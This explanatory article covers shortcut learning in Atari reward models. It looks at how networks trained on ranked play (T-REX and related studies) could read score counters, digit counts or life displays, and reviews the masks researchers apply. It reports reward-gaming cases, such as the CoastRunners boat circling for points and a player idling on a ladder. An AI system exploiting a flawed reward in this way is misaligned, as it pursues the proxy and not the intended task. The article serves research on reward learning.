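# Score counters and on-screen artifacts as shortcuts in learned Atari reward models

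## How a reward network learns from ranked Atari play

A reward network is a neural network that takes a few frames of a video game and outputs a number, which a second program uses as its reward while it learns to play. Researchers build such networks for tasks where nobody can write a good reward by hand. They often test them on Atari 2600 games, and they train them on comparisons between better and worse stretches of play. Atari games show the score on the screen, usually with lives and other counters. A network can get the comparisons right by reading these counters, without learning anything about good play, so researchers usually cover those parts of the screen before training.

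The second program, the player, learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and over many rounds shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. The reward in an Atari game is usually the change in the score. When a reward network replaces the score, any fault in the network can make the player play badly.

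### The Atari observation

An Atari emulator outputs colour images of 210 by 160 pixels, sixty times a second. Most learning programs convert each image to greyscale and shrink it to 84 by 84 pixels, following *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN) and trained it on seven games from pixels. The player usually picks an action only every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats that action in between. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that some games draw an object only on every other frame, which worked on 1970s televisions because their phosphors faded slowly. The software therefore merges two successive frames so that these objects stay visible.

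Each observation is a stack of the last four processed pictures, which contains 84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224, brightness values. According to *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), such a stack covers 16 game frames, or a little over a quarter of a second. Stacking captures motion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a single picture of Pong shows only where the ball is, while several in a row also show its speed and direction. *JAXtari* (2026), a new version of the Atari test environment, still uses the same sizes and the same stack of four.

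The playfield and the counters share this one image, and the network has no separate input for either. A status display is any part of the screen that shows information about the game, such as the oxygen meter in the submarine game Seaquest. The software that shrinks the image determines whether a status display remains in it. The DQN paper reduced each image to 110 by 84 pixels and then cropped it to a square that roughly covered the playing area. In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019), preprocessing removed the visible score from most games as a side effect. Other software resizes the whole frame to fit the square, as in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), which keeps everything at the edges of the screen.

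As a precaution, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the score area with a constant black background in all seven of their Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. This is a mask, a fixed area of constant colour that covers part of the frame and keeps what lies underneath out of the network's input.

### Why learn a reward from rankings

Atari games are useful as a test because they already have a reward. Researchers can hide the points while the reward network and the player train, then measure the true return, which is the total points the trained player earns in one episode. Real tasks rarely allow such a check. Christiano and colleagues gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks for which a suitable reward is hard to construct.

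People can supply the missing information by comparing clips of play. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, but their method needs many comparisons. For each Atari game, raters answered 5,500 queries about pairs of clips one to two seconds long. They answered most of the queries while the player was training.

A reward can also be learned from recordings of someone playing. Inverse reinforcement learning does this, typically by searching for a reward under which the recorded play is nearly optimal. If the recorded play was poor, a player trained on that reward will probably be poor too. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, wanted a reward that could train a player to outperform its demonstrators. Their method, Trajectory-ranked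 Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX), starts from recorded games ranked from worst to best, without the reward for each step. The learned reward must give a higher total to a higher-ranked game. This requirement rules out some useless rewards. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any set of recordings look optimal, as Brown and colleagues point out, but it cannot rank one game above another.

The order is also cheap. Ranking 12 games takes at most 66 comparisons, and a person can make all of them before training starts.

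### T-REX step by step

To get games of varying quality, Brown and colleagues trained a player on the true score with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that alternates between collecting play and updating the policy. Its objective, set out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), removes the incentive for very large changes in one update. They saved a copy of the player at every 50th update and recorded 12 full games from the saved copies. PPO learned Seaquest so quickly that they saved a copy at every fifth update instead. In the racing game Enduro, it scored nothing until after update 3,000, so they began saving copies at 3,100. The demonstrations were deliberately weak, and the best of the 12 Breakout games scored 32 points.

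True return then put the 12 games in order. From here on the reward network receives the order and no points. The order does come from the points, however, and in most of these games the score counter shows those same points. (In further tests paid workers ranked the games from video, with more errors.)

Twelve games give a neural network few examples to learn from, so T-REX trains on snippets, which are short runs of consecutive observations from one game. For each training example, the program picks two games of different rank, cuts a snippet of the same length from each, and ranks the snippets in the same order as the games. Brown and colleagues drew 6,000 pairs of snippets this way, about 90 for each of the 66 pairs of games, with 50 to 100 observations per snippet. A snippet lasts roughly three to seven seconds at 15 observations a second, the rate Christiano and colleagues give for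 the same kind of set-up.

For Atari there is an extra rule about where the snippets start. Call the worse game $\tau_i$ and the better game $\tau_j$. The program first takes a random snippet from the worse game, starting at time step $t_i$. It then takes a snippet of equal length from the better game, starting at a time step $t_j$ such that

$$t_i \leq t_j.$$

The snippet from the better game starts no earlier than the one from the worse game. If the worse game's snippet starts at observation 400, the better game's may start at 400 or 900, but not at 100.

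Brown and colleagues found that this rule worked better than choosing snippets freely, and they suggested two reasons. It removes pairs that match a late part of a worse game with an early part of a better one, and it encourages a reward that keeps rising as the player makes progress. Both reasons are conjectures, since the paper gives no figures that would separate them. The rule also has a side effect. The preferred snippet tends to come from later in its game, so elapsed time correlates with the label. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025), which applies T-REX's loss to stored data at the games company Electronic Arts, does not use the rule and starts its snippets at random time steps.

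Enduro was again an exception. Training on short snippets produced a player that scored no points, so Brown and colleagues used 2,000 pairs of whole games, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

The reward network itself is small. Four convolutional layers, which pick up local patterns in the image, feed one layer of 64 units, and that layer feeds a single output. For each observation $s$ the network outputs a predicted reward $\hat{r}_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable weights. T-REX adds up the predictions over a snippet. Write $\tilde{\tau}_i$ for the snippet from the worse game and $\tilde{\tau}_j$ for the snippet from the better one. The two totals are

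$$\hat{J}_i = \sum_{s \in \tilde{\tau}_i} \hat{r}_\theta(s), \qquad \hat{J}_j = \sum_{s \in \tilde{\tau}_j} \hat{r}_\theta(s).$$

A softmax, a formula that turns any set of numbers into probabilities, then gives the predicted probability that the second snippet is the better one:

$$P(\tilde{\tau}_i \prec \tilde{\tau}_j) = \frac{\exp(\hat{J}_j)}{\exp(\hat{J}_i) + \exp(\hat{J}_j)}.$$

The sign $\prec$ means "ranks below", and $\exp$ is the exponential function. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, from 1952. Christiano and colleagues, who used it before T-REX, compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players. The difference in total predicted reward between two clips gives the chance that a person prefers one of them, just as the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

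Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct order, summed over the training pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tilde{\tau}_i \prec \tilde{\tau}_j} \log P(\tilde{\tau}_i \prec \tilde{\tau}_j).$$

If the better snippet's total is 2 higher than the other's, $P$ is about 0.88 and the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss. If the totals are equal, $P$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the worse snippet's total is 2 higher, $P$ drops to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13. Over 50 observations, an average difference of 0.04 per observation produces a gap of 2. The loss depends only on the gap $\hat{J}_j - \hat{J}_i$. Adding the same constant to every prediction leaves the gap unchanged, because the snippets are equally long and both totals rise by the same amount. Each pair pushes the weights towards a wider gap,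 in proportion to $1 - P$, so the push weakens as $P$ approaches 1.

After 30,000 training steps, Brown and colleagues froze the network and used its output as the reward to train a new PPO player for 50 million frames. They passed that output through a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The network received no new labels during this stage, so if the player reached a situation that the network rated wrongly, nothing in the procedure corrected the rating. Brown and colleagues used true return again only to evaluate the new players, which beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games with the score and lives masked throughout.

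### What the labels leave open

Each label records which of two games was better, but not why. Brown and colleagues write that ranking lets T-REX identify features that correlate with the order. They also write that T-REX infers why some demonstrations are better than others, but the first description is safer because the loss measures only correlation with the order. Rewarding any visible feature that tends to be larger in the better snippet will widen the gap in predicted return and lower the loss, whether or not the feature is connected with skill.

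T-REX's labeling method probably adds to the difficulty. A snippet gets its rank from the whole game, so a few seconds of aimless play from a good game can outrank a fine shot from a bad one. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the labels noisy. In the study by Christiano and colleagues, raters judged the clip itself, with written instructions to disregard whether one player had more lives or had reached a more advanced level. T-REX labels have no such restriction, and signs of how the whole game has gone can help predict them.

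A shortcut is a cue that predicts the training labels but doesn't itself make play good or bad. For example, the score counter in Space Invaders shows higher numbers in good games, but it only records the result of shooting aliens, which is what makes the play good.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the general problem with a toy task in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed places. Both position and shape distinguished stars from moons in the training pictures, and the network had learned only position.

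The same thing can happen with learned rewards, and an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. On comparisons held back from training, the networks picked the better run at least 92 per cent of the time, but robots trained on those rewards still did badly. An arm that should have reached for a target folded up and spun instead. It succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts, against 83 per cent for an arm trained on the true reward, yet the learned reward rated the spinning arm higher. These networks received lists of positions and speeds, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be with Atari images. The accuracy test would have the same weakness there, because held-back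 snippets from the same 12 games would contain the same counters and a network that reads them would pass.

Masks can hide counters in fixed places, but not progress cues, which are features of the playfield that show how far a game has gone. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and earns points for each brick it knocks out, so the missing bricks record past hits much as a counter does. It is harder to call this a shortcut, since knocking out bricks is the point of the game and a reward that rises as they disappear tends to favor good play. But T-REX assigns a reward to every observation, so a network that relied on the gaps in the wall would keep rewarding old hits at each step, including steps at which the player does nothing useful.

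## What a visible score gives a reward network: a worked example

An invented game shows how well a reward network can do using only the on-screen score. Its figures come from arithmetic, not an experiment. The game lasts 1,000 steps, each hit earns one point, and a counter in the corner shows the total. The training data consists of two recorded games. In the worse one, the player scores every 150 steps and finishes with 6 points, while in the better one, the player scores every 60 steps and finishes with 16.

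Suppose the reward network has learned to output 0.02 times the number on the counter and to ignore the rest of the picture. The training program cuts a snippet from each game, covering steps 605 to 654. The counter shows 4 throughout the worse game's snippet and 10 throughout the better game's. The predicted totals are

$$\hat{J}_i = 50 \times 0.02 \times 4 = 4, \qquad \hat{J}_j = 50 \times 0.02 \times 10 = 10.$$

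The predicted probability that the better snippet ranks higher is then

$$P = \frac{e^{10}}{e^{4} + e^{10}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6}} \approx 0.998,$$

and the pair adds about 0.0025 to the loss, against 0.69 for equal totals. The counter network has removed almost all of the loss on this pair, yet neither player scores in either snippet. Its output would be the same if the playfield were blank.

T-REX samples snippets so that the better game's starts no earlier than the worse game's, which makes this network look even more accurate. Both players score at a steady rate, so the better game's counter is never behind at an equal or later step. The network therefore ranks every permitted pair correctly, except for ties when both snippets come from the first 59 steps. Without the rule, it would rank some pairs incorrectly. For example, steps 125 to 174 of the better game show a 2, so the network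 would rank them below the worse game's snippet, which shows a 4. Real players score less regularly, so some errors would remain even with the rule.

### Level, digits and change

Reading an exact number from a small greyscale picture may be hard for a network with four convolutional layers. Cruder readings of the same display could also lower the loss, and they would reward a player for different things. The table compares three networks on the invented game, all of which ignore the playfield.

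| What the network reads | Output at each step | Predicted chance that the better snippet ranks higher | Pay for a point at step 100 | Pay for a point at step 900 | Pay for 100 idle steps with 10 on the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the score | 0.02 × score | 0.998 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Number of digits | 0.12 × digits | 0.998 | 0 (108 if it is the tenth point) | 0 (12 if it is the tenth point) | 24 |
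| Change in the display | 1 when the counter changes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A network that reads the counter's level keeps rewarding a point until the game ends. A point at step 100 raises the output by 0.02 for 900 steps, which adds 18 to the total reward. The same hit at step 900 adds 2. The network also rewards idle time, which can make a player too cautious. At step 900 of the better game the counter shows 15, so doing nothing for the last 100 steps yields a reward of 30. Suppose the player could try for one more point at the risk of ending the game at once. The point would add 2 and a failure would lose 30, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 6 per cent. Under the game's own points, a player with no other chance to score would lose nothing by trying.

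These amounts depend on how the player's training program treats the reward. Most programs count later rewards for less, and Christiano and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 per step on Atari. With that discount, a point at step 100 is worth about 2.0 when the player scores it and a point at step 900 about 1.3, so timing matters much less. The player still gets reward for idling. T-REX also passes the network's output through a sigmoid, which shrinks the early point's undiscounted value from 18 to about 4.5 and the late point's from 2 to about 0.5. The sigmoid turns an output of zero into 0.5, so surviving ten extra steps adds at least 5, more than the early point does.

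Learned Atari rewards have rewarded players for waiting even with the score covered. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) blacked out the score and trained players on rewards learned from comparisons. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must use a ladder to reach a key. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the learned reward was high in promising positions, and the player stayed on the top rung indefinitely. A level-reading network would have the same fault, because it rewards the player for being in a good position, not for improving it.

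Brown and colleagues masked the score so that the network would not learn to look only there and recognise, for instance, the number of significant digits. They did not test whether a network would do this without the masks. On the pair above, a digit-counting network gives totals of 6 and 12, and the loss is exactly the same as for level reading. The two networks differ on other pairs, such as a snippet showing 10 and a snippet showing 16, which the digit counter cannot rank because it gives them equal totals.

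For the player, only the tenth point matters until the hundredth. Between 10 and 99 a player earns as much by waiting as by scoring. Real games can have longer gaps. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the standard Atari test software, lists 20 points for hitting an enemy submarine or a killer shark in Seaquest. At that rate five hits bring the score to 100, and another 25 bring it to 600, the best score among Brown and colleagues' Seaquest demonstrations, without adding a digit. No demonstration reached 1,000, so the training data would leave the pay for a fourth digit undetermined. (Digit counting also requires a display without leading zeros.)

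A network can detect change because each observation contains four successive frames. If it compares the two newest, it outputs a reward once per change. If it responds to a difference between any of the four, it outputs a reward for three observations in a row. Either way, it gives the same reward for a 50-point hit as for a one-point hit, and it doesn't need to recognise any digits. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) concluded that their Seaquest network could predict reward in this way.

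The Seaquest network was trained on the true reward at each step, so the useful signal was a change in the score. A counter showing 10 doesn't reveal whether the player has just scored. Training on rankings favours reading the score's level instead. In the invented game, about five in six snippets from the better game contain a score change, against one in three from the worse game. A network that only detected changes would rank roughly 56 per cent of pairs correctly and 6 per cent wrongly, and would tie on the rest. Even with the best possible weight on a change, its average loss would stay near 0.46, while a network that read the level could bring the loss close to zero. The Seaquest result is therefore good evidence that a network will use a visible score, but weak evidence about whether T-REX would learn to read the level or detect changes.

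### Why the life counter could point either way

*OCAtari* (2023), a tool that extracts objects from Atari games, classes both the score and the number of lives as display items that give information about the player's performance. The score normally rises during a game and is higher in better games, so under T-REX's sampling rule both tendencies link a higher score to the preferred clip. Lives usually fall during a game, which links fewer lives to the preferred clip, but a better player may keep them longer, which would link more lives to it.

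Each player in the invented game starts with three lives and loses one at step 400 and another at step 700. If the snippets are short, those from the worse game start around step 500 on average and those from the better game around step 750. The worse game's snippets show 2.1 lives on average, and the better game's show 1.4. A network can therefore lower its loss by giving more reward when fewer lives are showing, even though the two players were equally careful. A player trained on that reward could earn more of it by deliberately losing two lives at the start.

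The result reverses if the worse player loses lives at steps 100 and 200 and the better player at steps 800 and 900. The average life counts are then 1.3 and 2.1, and the network would learn to reward more lives. With only 12 recordings, whether the network learns to reward more or fewer lives could depend on the timing of a few deaths. Brown and colleagues covered the life counter in every game, so their results don't show which it would learn.

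The player can also get information about lives from outside the screen image, because standard Atari training software ends an episode when a life is lost. Christiano and colleagues found that such endings encode information about the task even when the reward is hidden. They withheld both life-loss and end-of-game signals, so the player experienced one continuous episode. Ibarz and colleagues did the same. When a program generated the comparisons from the true score, both groups replaced the end of a game with a penalty, except in Pong, and the player had to learn about that penalty from the comparisons.

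### Is the shortcut harmless?

One could object that none of this matters because the score is the game's own measure of success, so a player that raises it is playing well however its reward network computes the reward.

This is correct if the network reads the score accurately and is used in the same game. A network that gave a reward of 0.02 for each point added to the counter would reproduce the game's own reward on a smaller scale, and the best strategy would not change. A network that only detects changes in the counter can also come close to the reward players ordinarily receive, because standard Atari training clips each reward to the range from −1 to 1, so a large bonus already counts the same as a single point. The player that Michaud and colleagues trained on their Seaquest reward did score points. In Pong, however, the display also shows the opponent's score, so a network that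 rewarded any change would reward the player for losing a point.

The reply fails for the cruder readings of the score. A network that only counts digits, for example, gives a player no more reward for 99 points than for 10. The reply also assumes that a high score means good play, which is not true of every game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a player trained on the score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored 20 per cent more than human players on average without finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) uses the same example to show that rewards given on the way to a goal can change the best strategy. If people ranked recordings of human races by who finished first, and the winners also tended to have more points,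 a score-reading network would fit those rankings. A player trained on that network could still learn to circle in the lagoon instead of finishing the race.

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a related failure in Sonic the Hedgehog, though in players rather than a reward network. The players trained on 47 levels and earned reward for moving horizontally through them. A player that saw only the scoreboard, which includes a timer, could still reach the training target of 5,000 reward. But relying on the scoreboard made players worse on other levels. When the researchers covered it with a black rectangle during training, performance on test levels rose by 10 per cent for both network designs they tried.

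Most tasks that need a learned reward have no visible score. Michaud and colleagues point out that when there is one, a network can predict the reward without learning anything complex about the game, so its success is little evidence of how it would do on harder tasks. Tasks without a score may still have other misleading cues. Their example is a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network could learn to reward braking when the light is on, although the light is not the reason for braking. *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, a toolkit for testing reward learning, removes such side information from its simulated robot tasks, but most of its Atari games still show the score on screen.

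A visible score would most weaken claims about intent. Brown and colleagues present T-REX as a way to infer what a demonstrator was trying to do. As part of their evidence, they compared predicted and true returns, including on playthroughs better than any demonstration, and found accurate extrapolation in five of eight Atari games. A network that only read the counter could easily pass this test. In the invented game, the level-reading network predicts a total of about 57 for the 6-point playthrough and 157 for the 16-point one. For a 100-point playthrough, far better than anything in its training data, it predicts about 990. These predictions rise almost in a straight line with the true score, even though the network has inferred nothing about the player's intent. Brown and colleagues avoided this particular problem by covering the score when learning and predicting rewards.

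## The masks used in three studies, game by game

Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. covered the score before Brown et al. did, but Brown et al. covered more of the screen than either. The table lists the regions each group reported covering.

| Game | Christiano and colleagues | Ibarz and colleagues | Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Score, enemy ship count | Score | Score, lives, sector number, enemy ship count |
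| Breakout | Score | Score | Score, lives |
| Enduro | Score, speedometer | Score | Score, lives, bottom half of the dashboard |
| Hero | Not used | Score | Score, lives, power level, inventory |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Not used | Score | Score, lives (human recordings only) |
| Pong | Score | Score | Score, lives |
| Private Eye | Not used | Score | Not used |
| Q*bert | Score | Score | Score, lives |
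| Seaquest | Score | Score | Score, lives, number of divers found, oxygen meter |
| Space Invaders | Score | Not used | Score, lives |

Brown and colleagues state the rule about score and lives for all games, so the table repeats it even for Pong, which has no lives. They also tested T-REX on recordings of novice human players in five games, including Ms. Pac-Man and Video Pinball, and mention no extra masks for those two. None of the three groups gives pixel positions for its masks. In games that show the score and lives side by side, a mask over the score area may have hidden both.

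### Reasons for covering each display

Christiano and colleagues wrote that they masked the score because a learner could "in theory" infer the reward trivially from it, and they wanted the learner to work from the complex events of the game instead. Ibarz and colleagues also wanted to prevent the learner from inferring the reward from the score. Brown and colleagues gave the most specific reason, the risk of digit counting. All three groups masked the score as a precaution, and none described a network that had actually read it.

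The authors gave no reason for masking most of the other displays, but possible reasons can be inferred from the games. In Beam Rider, the player shoots enemy ships, and a counter shows how many remain. Each kill lowers the counter and raises the score, so a network could detect kills from either number. Masking only the score would leave the same information visible in the counter.

According to Ibarz and colleagues, Enduro awards points continuously at a rate proportional to the car's speed, so a speedometer nearly displays the reward. Christiano and colleagues covered the speedometer. Brown and colleagues covered the bottom half of the dashboard to hide the car's position in the race, but left an odometer visible. This odometer may be the display that Christiano and colleagues called a speedometer. Ibarz and colleagues don't mention covering the dashboard. Their network's predicted reward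 followed the Enduro score closely, and they thought it had learned to pick out important events such as crashes. If the dashboard was visible, the network could also have used the car's speed shown there.

Only Brown and colleagues reported covering the life counters and Beam Rider's sector number, which fits their use of labels from whole games. Christiano and colleagues' raters judged only what happened in clips of about 1.7 seconds. The sector number rarely changes in so short a time, so it would seldom help a network predict their choices.

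The life counter could still help a reward network, because it drops when the player dies, and the instructions given to raters for several games described getting shot or hit as "very bad". But deaths are also visible in the playfield, and a network that penalises them is doing roughly what those raters wanted.

### Who sees the masked screen

A mask can change the images given to the reward network, the player and the human raters. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. gave the reward network the same images as the player, so their masks applied to both. Brown et al. wrote that they masked the displays "when learning and predicting rewards", which describes the reward network's input, but they did not state whether the player received the masked picture or the full screen.

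Masking the reward network's input is enough to prevent the shortcut, because only that network learns from the labels. A player that saw the score could use it to choose actions, for instance as a rough clock, but its reward would still come only from the reward network.

Masking the score only in the player's input would leave the shortcut in place. A reward network that based its reward on the current score would also give higher rewards as the game went on, so the player would receive different rewards for frames that looked identical to it. Masking both inputs avoids both problems and needs only one preprocessing step, but the player loses whatever else the mask hides.

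None of the three groups reports whether the video clips shown to human raters included the score. If raters can see the score, they can compare the points gained in each clip, and their labels then carry nearly the same information as the game's own reward. Otherwise, they have to judge the events in the clips.

The results offer some hints. Brown and colleagues showed pairs of recorded games to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with a brief description of each game's goal. They collected six answers per pair and kept the most common one, dropping pairs with a tie or a majority for "Not Sure". The resulting labels matched the true order in 88.1 per cent of pairs for Breakout, but in only 63.0 per cent for Beam Rider and 58.6 per cent for Enduro, where guessing would give about 50. Workers who read the final scores off the videos would have ranked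 nearly every Beam Rider pair correctly. Either the videos hid the score or many workers ignored it. (Brown and colleagues expected some workers to answer at random.)

Ibarz and colleagues found that their human rater in Pong and Breakout prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. In Q*bert, where the player changes the colour of tiles by jumping on them, the reward learned from human labels did not reflect small differences, such as whether the player had covered one tile or two. A rater who compared score counters would probably have noticed these differences, so the Q*bert labels too seem to be based on events in the game rather than on the counter.

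### Masks that hide useful information

A player can usually play well without the score, but needs some of the other displays to decide what to do next. In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its air runs out, and bringing up a full set of divers earns many more points than shooting an enemy. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to favour picking up divers and to treat running out of air as very bad. Brown and colleagues hid both the oxygen meter and the number of divers found.

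They did not explain why they covered these two displays. The number of divers goes up when the player does well, much like a score. The oxygen meter falls while the submarine stays underwater, so a network could use it as a clock to tell which snippet came later, and T-REX's sampling rule tends to make the later snippet the preferred one. Both displays could help a network predict the labels for the wrong reasons.

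Hiding the oxygen meter probably matters more for the player than for the reward network. The reward network can penalise a death when it happens, even with the meter hidden, but the player has to anticipate the danger. The player's observation covers only about a quarter of a second, so without the meter it cannot distinguish a full tank from a nearly empty one or learn to surface when air is low. If Brown and colleagues showed their player the full screen, this mask may have done little harm.

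The number of divers is different because the game's reward depends on it. Surfacing earns a bonus only with a full set of divers. With the number hidden, surfacing with and without a full set can look identical, and the network then has to give both the same reward. Hiding the number probably did little harm here, since the best Seaquest demonstration reached only 600 points and may not have included the bonus.

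We can't tell from the three studies' scores how much the extra masks hurt performance. T-REX agents averaged 747 points in Seaquest. Ibarz and colleagues, who mention no mask over the oxygen meter, reached about 1,000 with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. They report that Christiano and colleagues reached about 1,200 with 5,500 comparisons. All three scores are far below the 12,400 points of an agent that learned from expert demonstrations and the true reward.

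Ibarz and colleagues also report that their player never learned to resurface, even though their description suggests that the oxygen meter was visible to it. They attribute this to replacing end-of-game signals with a small penalty, which the player made up for with the extra shooting time it gained by staying down. They add that comparisons between clips did not convey how much more the divers were worth than the enemies.

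In Hero, a maze game in which the player blows up walls, rescues people and destroys enemies, Brown and colleagues covered the power level and the inventory. Their T-REX agent scored 0, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235. The covers may not be the cause, because T-REX also scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge and did worse than the best human recording in Ms. Pac-Man, and Brown and colleagues list no extra covers for either game. They attribute the failures to the difficulty of navigating a maze while balancing several objectives, and to poor extrapolation in Hero. Without a second run that left the power level and inventory visible, it is unclear whether the covers made Hero harder.

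### A misaligned mask

Ibarz and colleagues discovered by accident that the position of a mask can matter a great deal. They trained their players using deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which first teaches a player to copy recorded actions, in this case an expert game tester's, and then keeps using the recordings while the player practises. At one point, the black patch over the score was slightly misaligned between the recordings and the live game, and the player's scores fell to zero in the games that relied heavily on demonstrations. Elsewhere they name Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert as the games that depended most on demonstrations. Their players normally averaged between 3,000 and 52,000 points in these four.

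They do not give the size of the error. A patch one row too tall would change at most 84 of the 7,056 brightness values in each picture, or 1.2 per cent. They concluded that DQfD is extremely sensitive to small differences between the recordings and the player's own experience. They tried to make the player less sensitive by adding noise and strengthening regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, but every attempt hurt performance significantly.

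The accident affected the player, and Ibarz and colleagues report no effect on the reward network. A similar mistake could mislead a reward network, though. In some of their experiments, a program added up to 1,000 training pairs, each made of a clip of expert play and a clip of the new player's, and labelled the expert's clip as better. If the mask sat in a different place in the expert's clips, its position alone would predict all of these labels and give the reward network a shortcut.

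A difference in masking between recordings and live frames is less of a risk for T-REX during training, because T-REX compares recordings only with each other and the same error would appear in all of them. The mismatch would still appear later, when the reward network rates live play. Running the same masking code on the recordings and the live frames, at the same stage of preprocessing, should prevent both problems.

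### The missing unmasked comparison

None of the three groups reports a run with the displays left visible. Christiano and colleagues tested several changes to their method on Atari, such as choosing clips at random, training one reward network instead of three and collecting labels only at the start, but none of these removed the mask. Ibarz and colleagues varied the number of labels, the use of demonstrations and the rate of labelling errors, while Brown and colleagues compared T-REX with two methods that imitate the demonstrator. T-REX's success in seven of eight games therefore shows that a masked network can learn a useful reward, but not that an unmasked network would have failed.

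Researchers could start by training a second T-REX network on the same 12 recordings and the same pairs, without the masks, and then changing the digits on the screen to see whether its predictions change. This would take little compute. Training agents on both rewards would take more, since each agent needs 50 million frames and results vary between runs. A third network with only the score and lives covered would help show the effect of hiding the oxygen meter or the inventory.

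*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) also masked the score and lives in the demonstrations. It presents Bayesian REX, which draws 200,000 samples from the range of reward functions that fit the rankings, whereas T-REX learns a single one. The experiments used five Atari games and the same 12 demonstrations per game as T-REX. Average true return was higher than the best demonstration's in all five games and higher than T-REX's in three. Every run used the masks, so these results also don't show what effect the masks had.

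The closest evidence on a visible score comes from Michaud and colleagues, whose networks learned from true rewards. They recommend removing the score display when testing reward learning on Atari.

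## Seaquest and Breakout with the score left visible

Michaud and colleagues trained reward networks on Breakout and Seaquest with the score left visible. They found that the Seaquest network's output depended mostly on the score display, while the Breakout network's depended mostly on the ball. They traced the difference to how soon each game updates its display after the player scores. To their knowledge, nobody had applied tools for interpreting neural networks to a reward function before.

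### Training on the true reward

The networks learned by regression to predict the true reward at each step of an expert player's recorded play. The reward was 1 if the player had just scored and 0 otherwise. Each network was convolutional and received the usual stack of four greyscale frames, the newest showing the game just after the step in question. The training used no rankings or human judgments.

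Learning rewards by regression is easier than learning them from rankings because every step has an exact label. Michaud and colleagues expected regression to give more accurate rewards than complex methods trained on noisy human data, so they found it striking that faults still appeared.

The researchers inspected the networks directly because a trained player's results can be hard to interpret. If the player does badly, the reward may be wrong, or the player may have failed to learn from a good reward.

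### How a blur-based occlusion map works

An occlusion map shows how much a network's output changes when a small region of the image is obscured. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) developed a version for game-playing networks that blurs the region, and Michaud and colleagues adapted it to predicted reward.

The program first makes a blurred copy of the whole picture, using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. It then mixes this copy into the original around one chosen pixel $(i, j)$:

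$$I'_{ij} = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(I) \odot M_{ij}.$$

Here $I$ is the original picture, $A(I)$ is the blurred copy, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. $M_{ij}$ is a grid of weights that peaks at the chosen pixel and fades with distance. Greydanus and colleagues used a Gaussian with a variance of 25, so a weight of 1 at the centre falls to about 0.61 five pixels away and 0.14 ten pixels away. A ball or a digit near the centre becomes a smudge, while the rest of the picture barely changes.

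The program runs the network on both pictures and compares the outputs. For a network with a single output, Greydanus and colleagues took half the squared difference. With predicted reward as the output, that measure is

$$S_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat{r}(I) - \hat{r}(I'_{ij})\right)^2.$$

For example, if blurring the ball lowers the prediction from 1 to 0.2, the region around the ball gets a value of 0.32. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 256 positions on their 80 by 80 pictures. They then enlarged the grid of values into a heat map. Researchers call the regions with high values salient.

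A patch of constant colour would be simpler, and Brown and colleagues used small patches of background colour for their maps of T-REX networks. Greydanus and colleagues preferred a blur because a patch adds new edges and colours that the network may respond to. Michaud and colleagues point out that blurring can also hide changes between the frames in a stack, which matters for a score that has just gone up. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses a blur with the same variance of 25 to measure effects on an inner layer of a network.

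Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether the maps can expose a shortcut. They trained players to predict an expert's actions in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that gave away the expert's most likely action. Control players saw random hint pixels instead. Both kinds of player reached human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games. Thirty-one students watched both kinds of player in Breakout. The share who judged the control player's strategy more robust rose from 35.5 to 58.1 per cent after they saw the maps.

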